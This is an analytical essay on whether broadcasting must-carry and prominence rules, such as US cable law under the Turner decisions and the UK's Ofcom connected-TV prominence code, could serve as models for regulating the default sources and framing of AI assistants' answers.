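# Prominence and must-carry rules as a model for regulating AI assistant defaults

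## Prominence rules, must-carry rules and AI defaults explained

A must-carry rule legally requires a distributor, such as a cable company, to make a given service available to its users. A prominence rule legally requires that given services or content be easy to find, for example through their position on a screen. *Exploring Must-Carry for News in the Platform Economy*, a survey by Radsch and Schiffrin for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), traces must-carry rules for specific content to the United States in the 1960s, when cable television was growing and lawmakers wanted households to keep their local stations. Other countries later adopted rules for national channels, minority languages or public broadcasters, and some now apply related duties to smart TVs and online platforms.

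AI assistants are systems that answer requests in generated text or speech. They include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, voice assistants, and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google put the audience of AI Overviews at more than two billion people in July 2025. When someone asks an assistant about a tax reform and names no newspaper or point of view, the assistant still has to select sources and put the facts in some order. Its default is what it presents in such cases. The framing of an answer is its choice of facts, terms, order and viewpoints.

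Some default is unavoidable. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that telling news-selection software to avoid false information gives no guidance on which true information to pick. So companies already set defaults for assistants, and the open question is whether the law should influence those defaults, as it does television channel lists.

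### Five kinds of duty

The terms used in this field are vague and overlapping, according to Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues (2025), who group nearly everything under "visibility policies" in a policy manual for the OSCE. For AI assistants, it helps to distinguish five duties, because they would apply to different parts of the system.

- Carriage: the distributor must offer the service at all. Cable operators in the United States must carry local broadcast stations.
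- Prominence: the distributor must make the service easy to find. European Union law lets member states require appropriate prominence for audiovisual services "of general interest".
- Non-discrimination: the distributor must not treat comparable media worse without good reason, but need not prefer anyone. Germany's State Media Treaty forbids platforms to depart from their general ranking and moderation rules for particular journalistic content without an objective justification.
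- Content quota: a set share of the output must be of a certain kind. Australia requires commercial television stations to broadcast at least 55% Australian content.
- Attribution or payment: the distributor must name, link to or pay the source. Canada's Online News Act compels large platforms to pay news publishers.

Each of these rules can fail when another is missing. Canada's payment law did not require platforms to carry news, so Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram and owed nothing. When a service is carried but not made prominent, users may not come across it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's IRIS Special (2023) asks whether availability is enough when public interest content may drown in "digital noise", and South Africa's competition authority has proposed going beyond carriage to address what it calls findability. Schiffrin and colleagues point out that a non-discrimination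 duty does nothing for the media when a platform demotes all news equally.

Carrying one more publisher costs an online platform next to nothing, but giving that publisher a good position may displace something that earns advertising money. Radsch and Schiffrin expect platforms to resist for that reason.

### Why governments intervene

The oldest justification for must-carry rules is that broadcast spectrum and cable capacity were limited. If a cable operator filled its system with other channels, a local station had no comparable way to reach that operator's subscribers. Radsch and Schiffrin trace the legal idea to the "essential facilities" doctrine of competition law, under which a firm that controls something its rivals cannot do without may have to let them use it.

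A second argument is that public broadcasters lack the bargaining power to negotiate a good place on platforms and connected devices. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) makes this argument in *Public Service Media and Prominence* (2023). Its members are those broadcasters and would benefit most from the rules it proposes, so its word alone should not count for much. But the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, says much the same of regional, local and community media in its *Guidance Note on the Prioritisation of Public Interest Content Online* (2021). Meta's exit from news in Canada also suggests that the imbalance is real.

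Reliable information that many people share also has public value. The Council of Europe hopes that prominence can slow the drift towards increasingly partisan content and help restore trust in public information, including health messages. Schiffrin and colleagues extend this concern to chatbots, which create "audiences of one" by tailoring each response to one person, though they concede that there is little research on this.

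Only the first argument depends on scarce channels, and it mostly doesn't apply online, where bandwidth is practically unlimited. The bargaining argument depends on there being a few powerful distributors, so it is weaker where people can easily switch to a rival. The argument from shared information depends on neither condition. That makes it the broadest of the three, but also the easiest to abuse, because any government can claim that the public needs the information the government likes.

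Radsch and Schiffrin try to preserve the scarcity argument by saying that attention is now the scarce resource. Attention is scarce, which explains why position is worth competing for, but this alone seems a weak justification for a legal duty. Attention has always been scarce, for books as much as for broadcasts, and democracies do not usually tell bookshops what to put in the window. The case still has to rest on the distributor's power or the value of the information. Scarce attention does mean, however, that giving some content prominence always disadvantages other content. A cable with spare capacity can add a station without displacing another, but ranking some content higher obscures other content, as the Council of Europe notes.

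### How an assistant arrives at a sourced answer

No company publishes the whole process, but documentation from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is enough to reconstruct it fairly well.

1. Training. The company trains a language model on a very large body of text and then rewards it for the kind of answer the company wants. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes training Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. This is the first place where people at the company choose framing. They also choose the training text, but no single source remains visible in the finished model.

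2. Instructions from the company. Before the user's question, the model receives standing instructions, called a system prompt. Anthropic uses them to repeat its rules on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, so framing is chosen here as well. Outsiders see only part of this text. The software developer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that Claude, when asked, described separate blocks of rules on web search and citation that do not appear in the core prompt Anthropic publishes.

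3. The decision to search. ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* likewise leaves the decision to Claude. If no search takes place, the answer comes from training alone, and a duty about sources has nothing to act on. Google's equivalent is the decision whether to show an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest, with markedly lower rates on politically sensitive topics.

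4. Retrieval. The system turns the question into search queries of its own. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls this "query fan-out" and gives an example: a question about a lawn full of weeds may produce one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. OpenAI sends rewritten queries to outside search providers and may add the user's rough location or saved memories, so that a vegan who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. The choice of sources begins here, and a little framing comes with it, since a query about herbicides finds different pages from one about hand weeding. Developers who build on Claude can also restrict the search to listed websites or block others, as Anthropic's current documentation explains.

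5. Ranking. The search system orders the pages it has found. Google relies on the same core ranking systems as ordinary search. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information, and promises no one a place. This step does more than any other to decide which sources the model gets to read.

6. Selection of passages. The system reviews the retrieved pages for specific information to use. Sources and framing are both at stake here: a page can rank high and contribute one figure, or contribute its whole account of a dispute.

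7. Wording. The model writes the answer, and most of the visible framing arises at this point. Google aims for neutrality in AI Mode, its longer conversational form of AI search, but *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) contains a frank warning: if most of what the web offers on a topic takes one view, the response may reflect that imbalance. Google adds that asking why an iguana is a good pet and why it isn't may produce different answers.

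8. Citation. The system attaches links. This is a further choice of sources, separate from the choice of what to read. Google described training its models to judge when and how to link, and in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* it writes of continuing work on how it shows and ranks links inside AI answers.

Websites and users can influence some of these steps. Google lets websites opt out of its AI features, and OpenAI needs a site to admit its crawler. Claude's users can turn web search off, according to a system prompt that Anthropic has published. Android Central reports that Google now makes the publishers a user has picked more visible in AI answers and labels them "Preferred". A source that a user has picked is no longer a default in the sense used here, but letting users pick is an alternative to a legal preference, although only for people who bother to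 change a setting.

The eight steps matter for regulation because an assistant's sources and framing are largely determined at different steps. An order to rank a public broadcaster higher would act at the fifth step and might not change the answer's wording. A rule on balanced wording would have to work through training, standing instructions or checks on the finished text, where broadcasters have no ranking to protect.

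### One answer instead of a list

Each service on a television menu occupies a slot, so regulators can specify the slots in law and an inspector can check whether the right service is in each one. A page of search results is less stable, but it is still a list that the company orders and the user picks from. Xu and colleagues describe AI Overviews as a break with this arrangement, because the user gets a written conclusion instead of a list of candidates.

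In an AI-generated answer, a link's position is no longer a good measure of its influence. The first link may support a trivial detail while the fourth source shapes every paragraph. A regulator also can't assume that rules for the results page will work for AI answers. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same query, and they infer that AI Overviews use a separate mechanism to choose sources. Query fan-out might explain much of the gap, since a page can rank well for a related query that the system ran but the user never typed. Either way, a prominence rule that covered only the first-page results would miss about 30% of the cited domains.

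An assistant also passes on its own paraphrase, whereas a cable company passes on the station's own programme. The paraphrase can be wrong, and it sometimes carries the station's name. In 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a misleading AI headline attributed to it, a case Schiffrin and colleagues cite as an example of the danger to media reputations. Legal prominence in AI answers would therefore expose a broadcaster to some of this risk. It might not bring many visitors, because readers who have the summary have less reason to click.

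Existing law has relied on the idea of a service, such as a channel or an app. *Towards Coherent Rules on the Prominence of Media Content on Online Platforms* (Ledger, 2023) suggests that the EU should clarify whether prominence covers only designated services or also single items taken from them. For an AI assistant, that is nearly the whole problem, because its answers consist of fragments. Regulating fragments pushes the state towards judging content. A duty on how an assistant frames a tax reform can hardly avoid involving a judgement of the reform's merits, whereas assigning a channel number requires no such judgement. The Council of Europe advises states not to oblige platforms to carry specific pieces of content, and to leave the definition of public interest content to independent bodies.

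Checking is also harder because two people who ask the same question may get different answers, depending on location, memory or small changes in phrasing. One screenshot therefore proves very little, and an inspector would need to ask many questions many times.

### Questions for every regime

The regimes that countries have built differ so much that comparison needs a fixed set of questions.

The EBU would apply the duty to every relevant gatekeeper but accepts that regulators might limit it to the largest, measured by users or devices sold. Schiffrin and colleagues find three approaches to who benefits in existing law and proposals: public service media only, public service media automatically and others on application, or any outlet that meets general criteria. Limiting the benefit to public service media is simple, but it amplifies the government's message where the public broadcaster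 lacks independence.

Even advocates disagree about who should decide which outlets or content qualify. The Council of Europe would give platforms considerable room to work out detailed criteria under independent oversight. Schiffrin and colleagues would rely on self-regulation by the media, with courts as a last resort, because they want neither platforms nor state entities to choose the outlets.

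A requirement to give "appropriate prominence" can demand a good deal of a distributor or almost nothing. The EBU asks for a place at the first level of the menu, which an inspector can verify. For AI, Schiffrin and colleagues propose that generated content link by default to the news sources beneath it. That can also be verified, but it doesn't determine which sources the assistant uses or how it words the answer. To check compliance, the Council of Europe suggests regular reports and outside audits, including figures on how many users opt out.

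The last question is whether the rules led people to find, watch or read more of the favoured material, and whether they knew more as a result. Schiffrin and colleagues, who advocate such policies, write that key questions remain about whether they improve trust in journalism or informed debate.

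## United States: cable television must-carry

In October 1992 the US Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act, which requires cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. After three years of hearings, Congress had concluded that cable endangered free television. More than 60% of households with a television subscribed to cable, most operators had a local monopoly, and operators competed with the stations for advertising. An operator therefore had the power and a motive to drop a local station or move it to a worse channel.

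### What the Act requires

The main duty, under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, requires a cable system with more than 12 channels to carry local commercial stations on up to one-third of them. A smaller system must carry at least three, unless it has 300 or fewer subscribers and drops no broadcast station. If more stations qualify than the quota covers, the operator largely chooses among them. A parallel section adds qualified local public stations that ask for carriage, so the total can exceed one-third.

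The Act also contains a prominence rule. A station may insist on its over-the-air channel number, or on the cable position it held on either of two past dates, unless it and the operator agree on another number. The operator must transmit the station's whole schedule to every subscriber without materially degrading the signal, and may not charge for doing so.

Enforcement begins with a letter from the station to the cable operator. The operator has 30 days to comply or explain itself, after which the station can complain to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable. The FCC must decide within 120 days, and it can order the operator to reposition the station or to carry it for at least a year. Compliance is easy to check by looking at whether the station appears on the right channel.

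A station can also turn down guaranteed carriage and negotiate for payment, an arrangement called retransmission consent. Cable operators at first refused to pay cash, according to Empiris (2009), a study that the National Association of Broadcasters distributes. Eisenach (2020) estimates that stations were collecting about $3.3 billion a year by 2013, nearly 15% of broadcast television revenue. Popular stations tend to negotiate because operators need them, and weaker ones rely on must-carry, so no official has to identify the stations most at risk. Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court saw it as a merit of the design that guaranteed carriage goes mainly to those stations.

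### Why the Supreme Court considered the rule neutral

Turner Broadcasting, the owner of CNN, and other cable companies challenged the Act soon after it became law. They sued under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them that cable operators are speakers, because choosing which channels to offer is an editorial act even when other people make the programmes. The Court also refused to give cable only the weaker protection that broadcasters have, because that protection rests on the scarcity of radio frequencies and cable had no comparable limit.

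Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech based on its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which survive if they advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and don't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

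By five votes to four, the justices placed must-carry in the second category. The majority reasoned that the Act benefits stations based on how and where they transmit. Every full-power station in the local market qualifies, whether commercial or public, English or Spanish, religious or secular. An operator can't reduce its duty by changing what it shows, because the quota depends only on the number of channels. The majority saw the Act's purpose as keeping free television available to the 40% of Americans without cable, whatever the programming. It pointed out that an operator might even have to drop an educational cable channel for a station with very little educational programming. This helped the government's case, since a law designed to promote educational content would hardly work that way.

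Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the dissenters, thought the majority was ignoring what Congress had written. In the Act's findings, Congress praised local news, public affairs coverage and educational programming, and she saw no reason for it to list these merits except to justify the preference. She compared the rule to an order that bookshops give a third of their shelves to non-profit publishers. Even if the government could reserve channels for news or education, she added, this Act did so badly, because it burdened CNN and the public affairs channel C-SPAN as much as pure entertainment channels.

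The majority, too, had doubts about the provision under which a low-power station can qualify only if the FCC finds, among other things, that its programming would meet local news needs that full-power stations neglect. The majority said this appears to favor some stations because of their content, but left the question to the lower court. This provision is the closest the Act comes to a preference for "trusted" sources.

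### The record behind the 1997 decision

The 1994 ruling settled which test applied, but not whether the Act passed it. Four justices wanted proof that local stations were in real danger. Stevens would have upheld the Act at once, but he voted with them to send the case back so that there would be a majority for one outcome. After another 18 months of fact-finding, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld must-carry in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997), again by five votes to four.

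The burden on cable operators turned out to be small. Of 11,628 cable systems, 94.5% had dropped nothing to make room for must-carry stations, and the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each, or roughly 780 nationwide. Local stations gained 5,880 channels, seven to eight for every service dropped. This was possible because operators used spare channels to meet their obligations 87% of the time. They still carried 99.8% of their earlier programming.

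The cable companies barely disputed these figures, but they argued that national averages concealed crowded urban systems and that the half of all systems with no free channels served two-thirds of subscribers. The majority answered that the 5,880 channels measured both the burden and the benefit of the rule, since operators would have dropped most of those stations without it. Counting channels is a reasonable way to compare the burden with the benefit, but it leaves out how many people watched them.

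The evidence that broadcasting was in danger was much more mixed. Courts had struck down earlier FCC must-carry rules in 1985 and 1987. In the period without rules, 31 stations closed and about 263 opened. But growth in the number of stations slowed from 4.5% in 1986 to 1.7% by 1992, and broadcast advertising revenue fell by 11% in real terms between 1986 and 1991, while cable's nearly doubled. The Court acknowledged that other causes, such as a recession, might explain these trends. It asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, and found that it had. The decision is therefore only weak evidence that broadcast television needed must-carry, even though it is strong authority that Congress may impose it.

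The majority also considered alternatives, one of which resembles the source settings that some AI assistants now offer. The cable companies suggested a switch that would let viewers change between cable and an aerial. But a 1991 survey had found that only 11.7% of cable-connected sets had both an aerial and such a switch, even after several years of a government programme to promote them. Only 38% of the households that owned a switch had ever used it.

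### Effects on stations and cable channels

Ford and Jackson (2000), in *Preserving Free Television?*, tested the Court's reasoning against audience data. They found that stations outside the big networks gained viewing share after must-carry took effect, which supports the claim that the rule helped preserve them. But the gain came entirely at the expense of network stations, not cable channels.

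That result is encouraging if the aim was to keep many separate stations alive. It is less so if the aim was to defend broadcasting as a whole against cable, because the rule seems to have shifted viewers between broadcast stations rather than drawn them from cable. Any comparison across those years also has to separate the rule's effects from those of other changes, such as the launch of two broadcast networks, The WB and UPN, in January 1995.

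Data on carriage decisions also give reason to doubt the motive that Congress attributed to cable operators. If operators dropped local stations to capture their advertising, the systems that sold advertising should have dropped the most, but they were less likely to drop local stations than systems that sold none. The dropped stations tended to have low ratings and to come from a different market. Operators therefore seem more likely to have been replacing unpopular channels than sabotaging stations, although the data don't rule out sabotage in particular cases.

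The payments for carriage are far larger than any effect in the must-carry figures, and Eisenach says they played a significant part in reviving broadcast television. Free TV Australia, a lobby for commercial broadcasters, circulates that study, so its revenue figures deserve more trust than its claim about the revival. In any case, the payments went to stations that had declined guaranteed carriage, so they are evidence about bargaining between cable companies and popular channels and shouldn't count as an effect of must-carry.

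### Newspapers and social media feeds

Cable was an unusually favourable case for the government. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), twenty years before the first Turner decision, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that looked milder. The law required a newspaper that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply free of charge, with equal space and prominence. The Court held that this intruded on editors' work and might lead newspapers to avoid criticising candidates, since criticism triggered the duty.

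In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons why cable was different from newspapers. First, must-carry didn't depend on anything the operator had said. Second, it wouldn't force operators to alter their own messages, and viewers were unlikely to think that the cable company endorsed every station it carried. Third, a cable operator controls the physical line into the home and can cut off a rival's programmes, whereas a newspaper with a local monopoly can't stop people from reading other newspapers.

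The law on social media is closer to Tornillo. Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms could remove, demote or label users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the cases back without a final decision because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws might cover, from email filters to ride-sharing apps. But the majority gave firm guidance on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It said that selecting, ordering and labelling other people's posts is expressive activity, and that a state may not interfere with it to advance its own vision of ideological balance. This principle applies whichever party is in power, so it would also raise doubts about federal orders on ideological bias in AI if they governed what private assistants tell the public.

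A duty to host other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if it alters or disrupts the host's own expression. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted a parade, whose organisers may choose the marchers, with a shopping centre, which had to let people hand out leaflets because its owner wasn't expressing anything. It also suggested that the answer might differ between curating a feed and delivering direct messages. The majority treated Turner as a case in which the government needed a special justification and had one, because must-carry was necessary to prevent the demise of local broadcasting.

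### Courts on AI output

The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI assistant's answer is protected speech. A federal judge in Florida faced the question in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked at length with a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. In another case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow has argued that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

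An August 2026 decision may matter more for source selection, although it concerned large technology companies in general. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which harshly criticizes the result, a federal district court in San Jose treated blocking speech as protected but recommending it as unprotected. If higher courts accepted that distinction, an assistant's choice of sources would look much easier to regulate. But the distinction is hard to reconcile with Moody, where the majority protected the ordering of posts as well as their removal.

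A judge can let a negligence claim over a suicide proceed against a chatbot company without implying that a legislature may require the chatbot to favor particular newspapers. The First Amendment has always allowed some liability for harmful speech, but it gives the government much less room to favor some speakers over others.

Lawyers who disagree about liability seem to agree that speech rights are involved. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice began with users' right to receive information. He noted that people have a right to read Aristotle, although Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He then cited a right to use tools of speech and the companies' own rights in how they design a model. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thought that some of the developers'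 choices were expressive but many were not. NetChoice represents technology companies, but the argument about listeners doesn't depend on their interests or on whether a machine can speak.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that if AI output is not protected, the government will decide which outputs are allowed. This is a serious objection to bans, but a weaker one to a rule that changes only the default, because users could still ask for any other source.

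### Which duties might survive

Suppose Congress required an assistant that answers a question about local events to display links to every licensed station in the area that had covered them. Stations would qualify by licence and location, as in the 1992 Act. The links could appear beside the answer under a separate label, so the company would not have to change its own wording. Congress would still need a record showing that assistants were depriving local stations of their audience and that the links would help. The government would have a fair chance of getting intermediate scrutiny, but even this law would be harder to defend than must-carry, because an assistant company does not control a physical connection to the home, as a cable operator does, and users who dislike its answers can open another app. The rule would also depend on the subject of the speech, since it would apply only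 to answers about local events.

If a rule favoured "trusted" sources instead of licensed stations, someone would have to decide which sources deserve trust, which is hard to do without judging their accuracy, standards or subject matter. That would make the preference content-based on O'Connor's view, and probably on the majority's too, given its unease about the low-power stations. Giving an independent body control of the list might reduce the risk of political abuse, but the law would still favour some speakers for the quality of what they publish. US law therefore pushes legislators towards crude criteria, because a rule that includes every licensed station, whatever its quality, is easier to defend than one that selects the best journalism. Supporters of prominence usually want something closer to the second kind of rule.

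A duty about framing would be the hardest to defend. If a statute required a balanced account of a tax reform, the company would have to change its own sentences. In Tornillo, the Supreme Court barred Florida from making a newspaper print someone else's reply. This duty would go further, because the company would have to write the reply itself and present it in its own product's voice. Under Moody, the state also could not rely on the most obvious justification, because a better balance of views is not an interest that lets it override private editorial choices.

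### The case for allowing more regulation

Supporters of stronger duties can reply that these precedents protect people who are expressing something, and that an AI company often isn't. In a separate opinion in Moody, Justice Samuel Alito would have required platforms to prove that they actually select and edit content, that the resulting compilation makes some collective point, and that hosting other speech impairs that point, as The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media* summarises. A chatbot gives millions of answers to unrelated questions, and no employee reads them before they appear, so it isn't obvious what collective point they make. In the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the removal of posts to an AI tool.

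The companies' position helps this argument. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) urges US courts to hold the companies accountable for harm. A company that denies responsibility for a harmful answer will find it awkward to claim the same answer as its editorial expression when a legislature wants to add a link. Under the 1997 decision, courts must also defer considerably to Congress's predictions about how a fast-changing industry will develop.

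This argument is good for the selection of sources, where automated ranking determines much of what is selected and the company may not intend any message. It is much weaker for framing, where rules such as Anthropic's on political neutrality are deliberate human decisions about how to present public controversies. Alito's test was also a minority position, so a lower court would have to follow the majority's broader protection of compilations.

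Another route is to treat assistants as common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone on equal terms. In her 1994 dissent, O'Connor wrote that Congress might conceivably treat cable operators this way by requiring them to open some channels to all comers, through a lottery or time-sharing. She found this less objectionable than must-carry because it wouldn't favor one speaker over another.

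That same feature limits its use here. A common carrier rule could perhaps stop an AI company from excluding a publisher from its search index without good reason, or from refusing to open a source that a user has named. It couldn't determine which sources the company should use when the user has named none, because an answer has room for only a few and a lottery would produce bad answers. AI companies also compose the answers they deliver, unlike telephone companies, which only connect calls. Common carriage therefore supports a non-discrimination duty at the point of access, but not a preferred default. O'Connor's simpler suggestion for that purpose was that Congress could subsidise the broadcasters it considers especially valuable.

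## United Kingdom: television guides, smart TVs and social media

The US Supreme Court upheld American must-carry because the rule favoured local stations for how they transmit, regardless of what they broadcast. British law instead openly favours a handful of named broadcasters. The BBC, ITV, STV, Channel 4, 5 and the Welsh-language S4C must keep their main channels free and available to everyone, meet quotas for original and regional programmes, and provide news. In exchange, they get the best places on the television guide, among other benefits. Officials call this bargain the "compact".

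Parliament has since extended the preference from channel numbers to apps, and the government is considering a version for social media feeds. Each extension has made it harder to define a good position and to check that a company provides it, and both tasks would be harder still for an AI assistant.

### Channel numbers

An electronic programme guide is the on-screen menu of channels and schedules. Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, must by law decide how prominent certain channels should be on it, and does so through a code for guide providers. In January 2021, Ofcom replaced the code's broad principles, which could fit several guide layouts. The first five slots now belong to public service channels, according to *Watch this Space* (2026), a Green Paper (consultation document) from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

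Prominence belongs to particular channels, so a broadcaster can't use its public duties on one channel to claim good slots for others it runs. Ofcom's code does not require prominence for spin-off channels such as E4, or for channels that repeat a schedule an hour later. It does require guide providers to offer viewers the right regional version of a channel in the main listings.

The rules for television guides have to be extended to guides on new devices. In May 2026 the media minister announced regulations that bring newer guides, such as those on Sky Glass and Freely, under Ofcom's supervision (Murray, 2026, *Television Selection Services and Electronic Programme Guides*). But the guide code doesn't cover on-demand apps, so it has no effect when a viewer switches on a smart TV and goes straight to Netflix.

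### Fifteen platforms and six apps

BBC iPlayer and ITVX have no channel number, so their place on a smart TV has until now depended on a private deal with the company that controls the home screen. Sometimes there was no deal, and in April 2020 several LG televisions went on sale without some of the broadcasters' apps. Broadcasters had been asking for a prominence law since 2015. Ofcom recommended one in 2019, and Parliament passed it as part of the Media Act 2024.

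The Act requires designated platforms to carry designated apps and to give them "appropriate" prominence. A platform here is the software behind the home screen of a smart TV, set-top box or streaming stick. The Culture Secretary designates the platforms after taking Ofcom's advice. Ofcom designates the apps, except for BBC iPlayer, which qualifies automatically. Ofcom's *The Media Act* (2026) explains that, in return, each app must contribute significantly to its owner's public service duties, and the broadcaster must set out that contribution every year.

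To decide which platforms were big enough, Ofcom counted the devices in UK homes that had each platform installed and that someone had actively used in the past year. It set the threshold at 700,000 devices. It found no differences in use by age, income or nation large enough to change its approach. Ofcom's *Final report to the Secretary of State* (2025) recommended 15 platforms. Eight are the systems of Amazon Fire TV, Android TV, Apple TV, Google TV, LG, Roku, Samsung and VIDAA. Sky, Virgin Media and YouView have two each (YouView's are on EE TV boxes and Sony sets), and the last is Freely, which the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and 5 own together. Ofcom added Freely late, when newer data showed that it had passed the threshold.

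Murray said in February 2026 that he was minded to accept the list, and laid the regulations before Parliament on 19 May. By June, Osborne Clarke's *UK Media Act* (2026) described all 15 platforms as designated.

The list names software versions, such as Roku OS 14 or Samsung's Tizen 7, 8 and 9. For platforms with several versions in use, Ofcom recommended covering only those on the market in July 2025 and their successors, which leaves out many older televisions. An AI assistant would be easier to designate because the company runs one current service for all users and can change it overnight. The user threshold would also be easy to apply to assistants. But a regulator could not assume, as Ofcom could for television platforms, that an assistant has a home screen whose layout changes slowly.

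### What the code asks for on the screen

"Appropriate" prominence means little until someone translates it into positions on a screen. Ofcom published a draft code for this in January 2026. According to two legal summaries, Wiggin's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms* and SCL's *Ofcom consults about public service content and accessibility on connected TV platforms*, the draft recommended the following:

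- The designated apps should be immediately visible and generally appear within the first nine tiles of an app menu.
- Public service programmes should get no less prominence than other programmes.
- Public service channels should come first wherever the platform lists live channels.
- When public service content is the most relevant match for a search, it should be the most prominent result.
- Platforms should clearly attribute public service content.

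The final version followed on 26 November. Ofcom's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms* (2026) broadly keeps the draft's proposals, and many of the changes are meant to clarify them.

These recommendations differ considerably in strength. The rules on tiles and live channels create preferences, since they put certain services ahead of others regardless of what the viewer might like. The rule on programmes requires only parity. The search rule is weaker than it looks, because it takes effect only when public service content is already the most relevant result, and the platform usually uses its own software to decide that. In practice, the rule is closer to a non-discrimination duty than to a preference, because it mainly stops a platform from giving the top place to something less relevant, perhaps because someone paid for it.

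The search rule would also be the easiest part of the code to adapt for an AI assistant. A comparable duty would bar the assistant from passing over a BBC report that is the best source for an answer. Few people would object to that, but it would be very hard to enforce, because the regulator would have to judge which source was best, which it does not have to do when counting tiles.

British Broadcasting Challenge, a campaign group, told Ofcom that the nine-tile rule was too weak. With six designated apps and nine tiles, a platform could put three commercial services ahead of BBC iPlayer and still comply, whereas the BBC is guaranteed the first slot on the programme guide. The group wanted the six apps next to one another. Its arithmetic is right, although being fourth on a screen of visible tiles is a much smaller disadvantage than being tenth.

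The *Communications Act 2003*, as amended by the Media Act, treats a platform that follows the code's recommendations as complying with its prominence duty. A company can choose another layout, but it must be ready to show that the result is still appropriate. This seems sensible for a technology that changes quickly, since Ofcom can revise a code much faster than Parliament can amend an Act.

### Deals, disputes and fines

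The law leaves broadcasters and platforms to negotiate the price and other terms of carriage, which must be consistent with "agreement objectives" in the Act. CMS's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms* (2026) describes Ofcom as the body appointed to police these objectives. If the two sides can't agree, they can take the dispute to Ofcom, which planned to consult in 2026 on guidelines for such cases. Ofcom can also fine a platform that breaches its duties up to £10 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

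The government expected the dispute procedure to make negotiations shorter and cheaper. One organisation it consulted predicted the opposite, because a party that expects a better result from the regulator has less reason to settle. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger will probably depend on how predictable Ofcom's first rulings are.

Australia has a simpler rule for smart TVs. Its law, also passed in 2024, has applied to new devices since 10 January 2026. It covers devices by type rather than by number of users, and it benefits all free-to-air broadcasters, including the commercial networks. Manufacturers must show the broadcasters' apps on the main screen and can't charge for doing so. This avoids most of the bargaining that Ofcom has to supervise, and manufacturers can find their duties in the statute itself. But the law gives broadcasters less help within the interface than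 Ofcom's code, which covers search results and individual programmes. It also does nothing for households that keep their old televisions.

### What is known about the effects

The British app rules have no measured effects yet, because the main duties have not started. KBY Technologies' *Ofcom Final Code* (2026) reported on 27 November that a start date had still not been set. For now, the best official account of what the rules might achieve is the government's impact assessment, which is limited.

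DCMS's *A principles-based framework for a new prominence regime for PSB online services* (2023) quantifies only one cost, about £1.49 million for broadcasters and platforms to familiarise themselves with the regime. DCMS predicted that guaranteed prominence would increase viewing of public service programmes and so benefit society, but it didn't quantify either the increase or the benefit.

In its assessment, DCMS found that most platforms already carried the big broadcasters' apps, so it assumed that requiring them to do so would add no cost. The new costs would come from regional services such as STV and S4C, which many platforms did not carry. If that is right, the carriage duty makes the most difference to small broadcasters. It would mainly protect the BBC against another dispute like the one over LG televisions, and any gain in the BBC's audience would have to come from more prominent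 placement.

Older changes to channel numbers could in principle show how much a channel's position in the guide affects its viewing. Comparing viewing before and after a move is the closest thing television offers to an experiment, but moves often coincide with other changes. BBC Three, for example, regained a place on the guide in 2022 because it was returning to broadcast television, so its audience that year can't be used to isolate the effect of its channel number.

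Evaluations of the new code will face the same problem. Viewing of the broadcasters' on-demand services grew by 9% in a year before the code existed (Roseveare, 2026, *Ofcom: Netflix first choice when seeking something to watch*), so a similar rise next year would not show that the code worked. The share of people who watch any content from traditional broadcasters in an average week fell from 78% in 2022 to 70% in 2025, so the code could help even if that share keeps falling. A convincing study would compare designated platforms with similar ones just below the 700,000 threshold, or use the dates on which different platforms change their menus. DCMS stated in 2023 that it would not review the policy itself, which makes it less likely that anyone will collect the data in time.

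### From the home screen to YouTube

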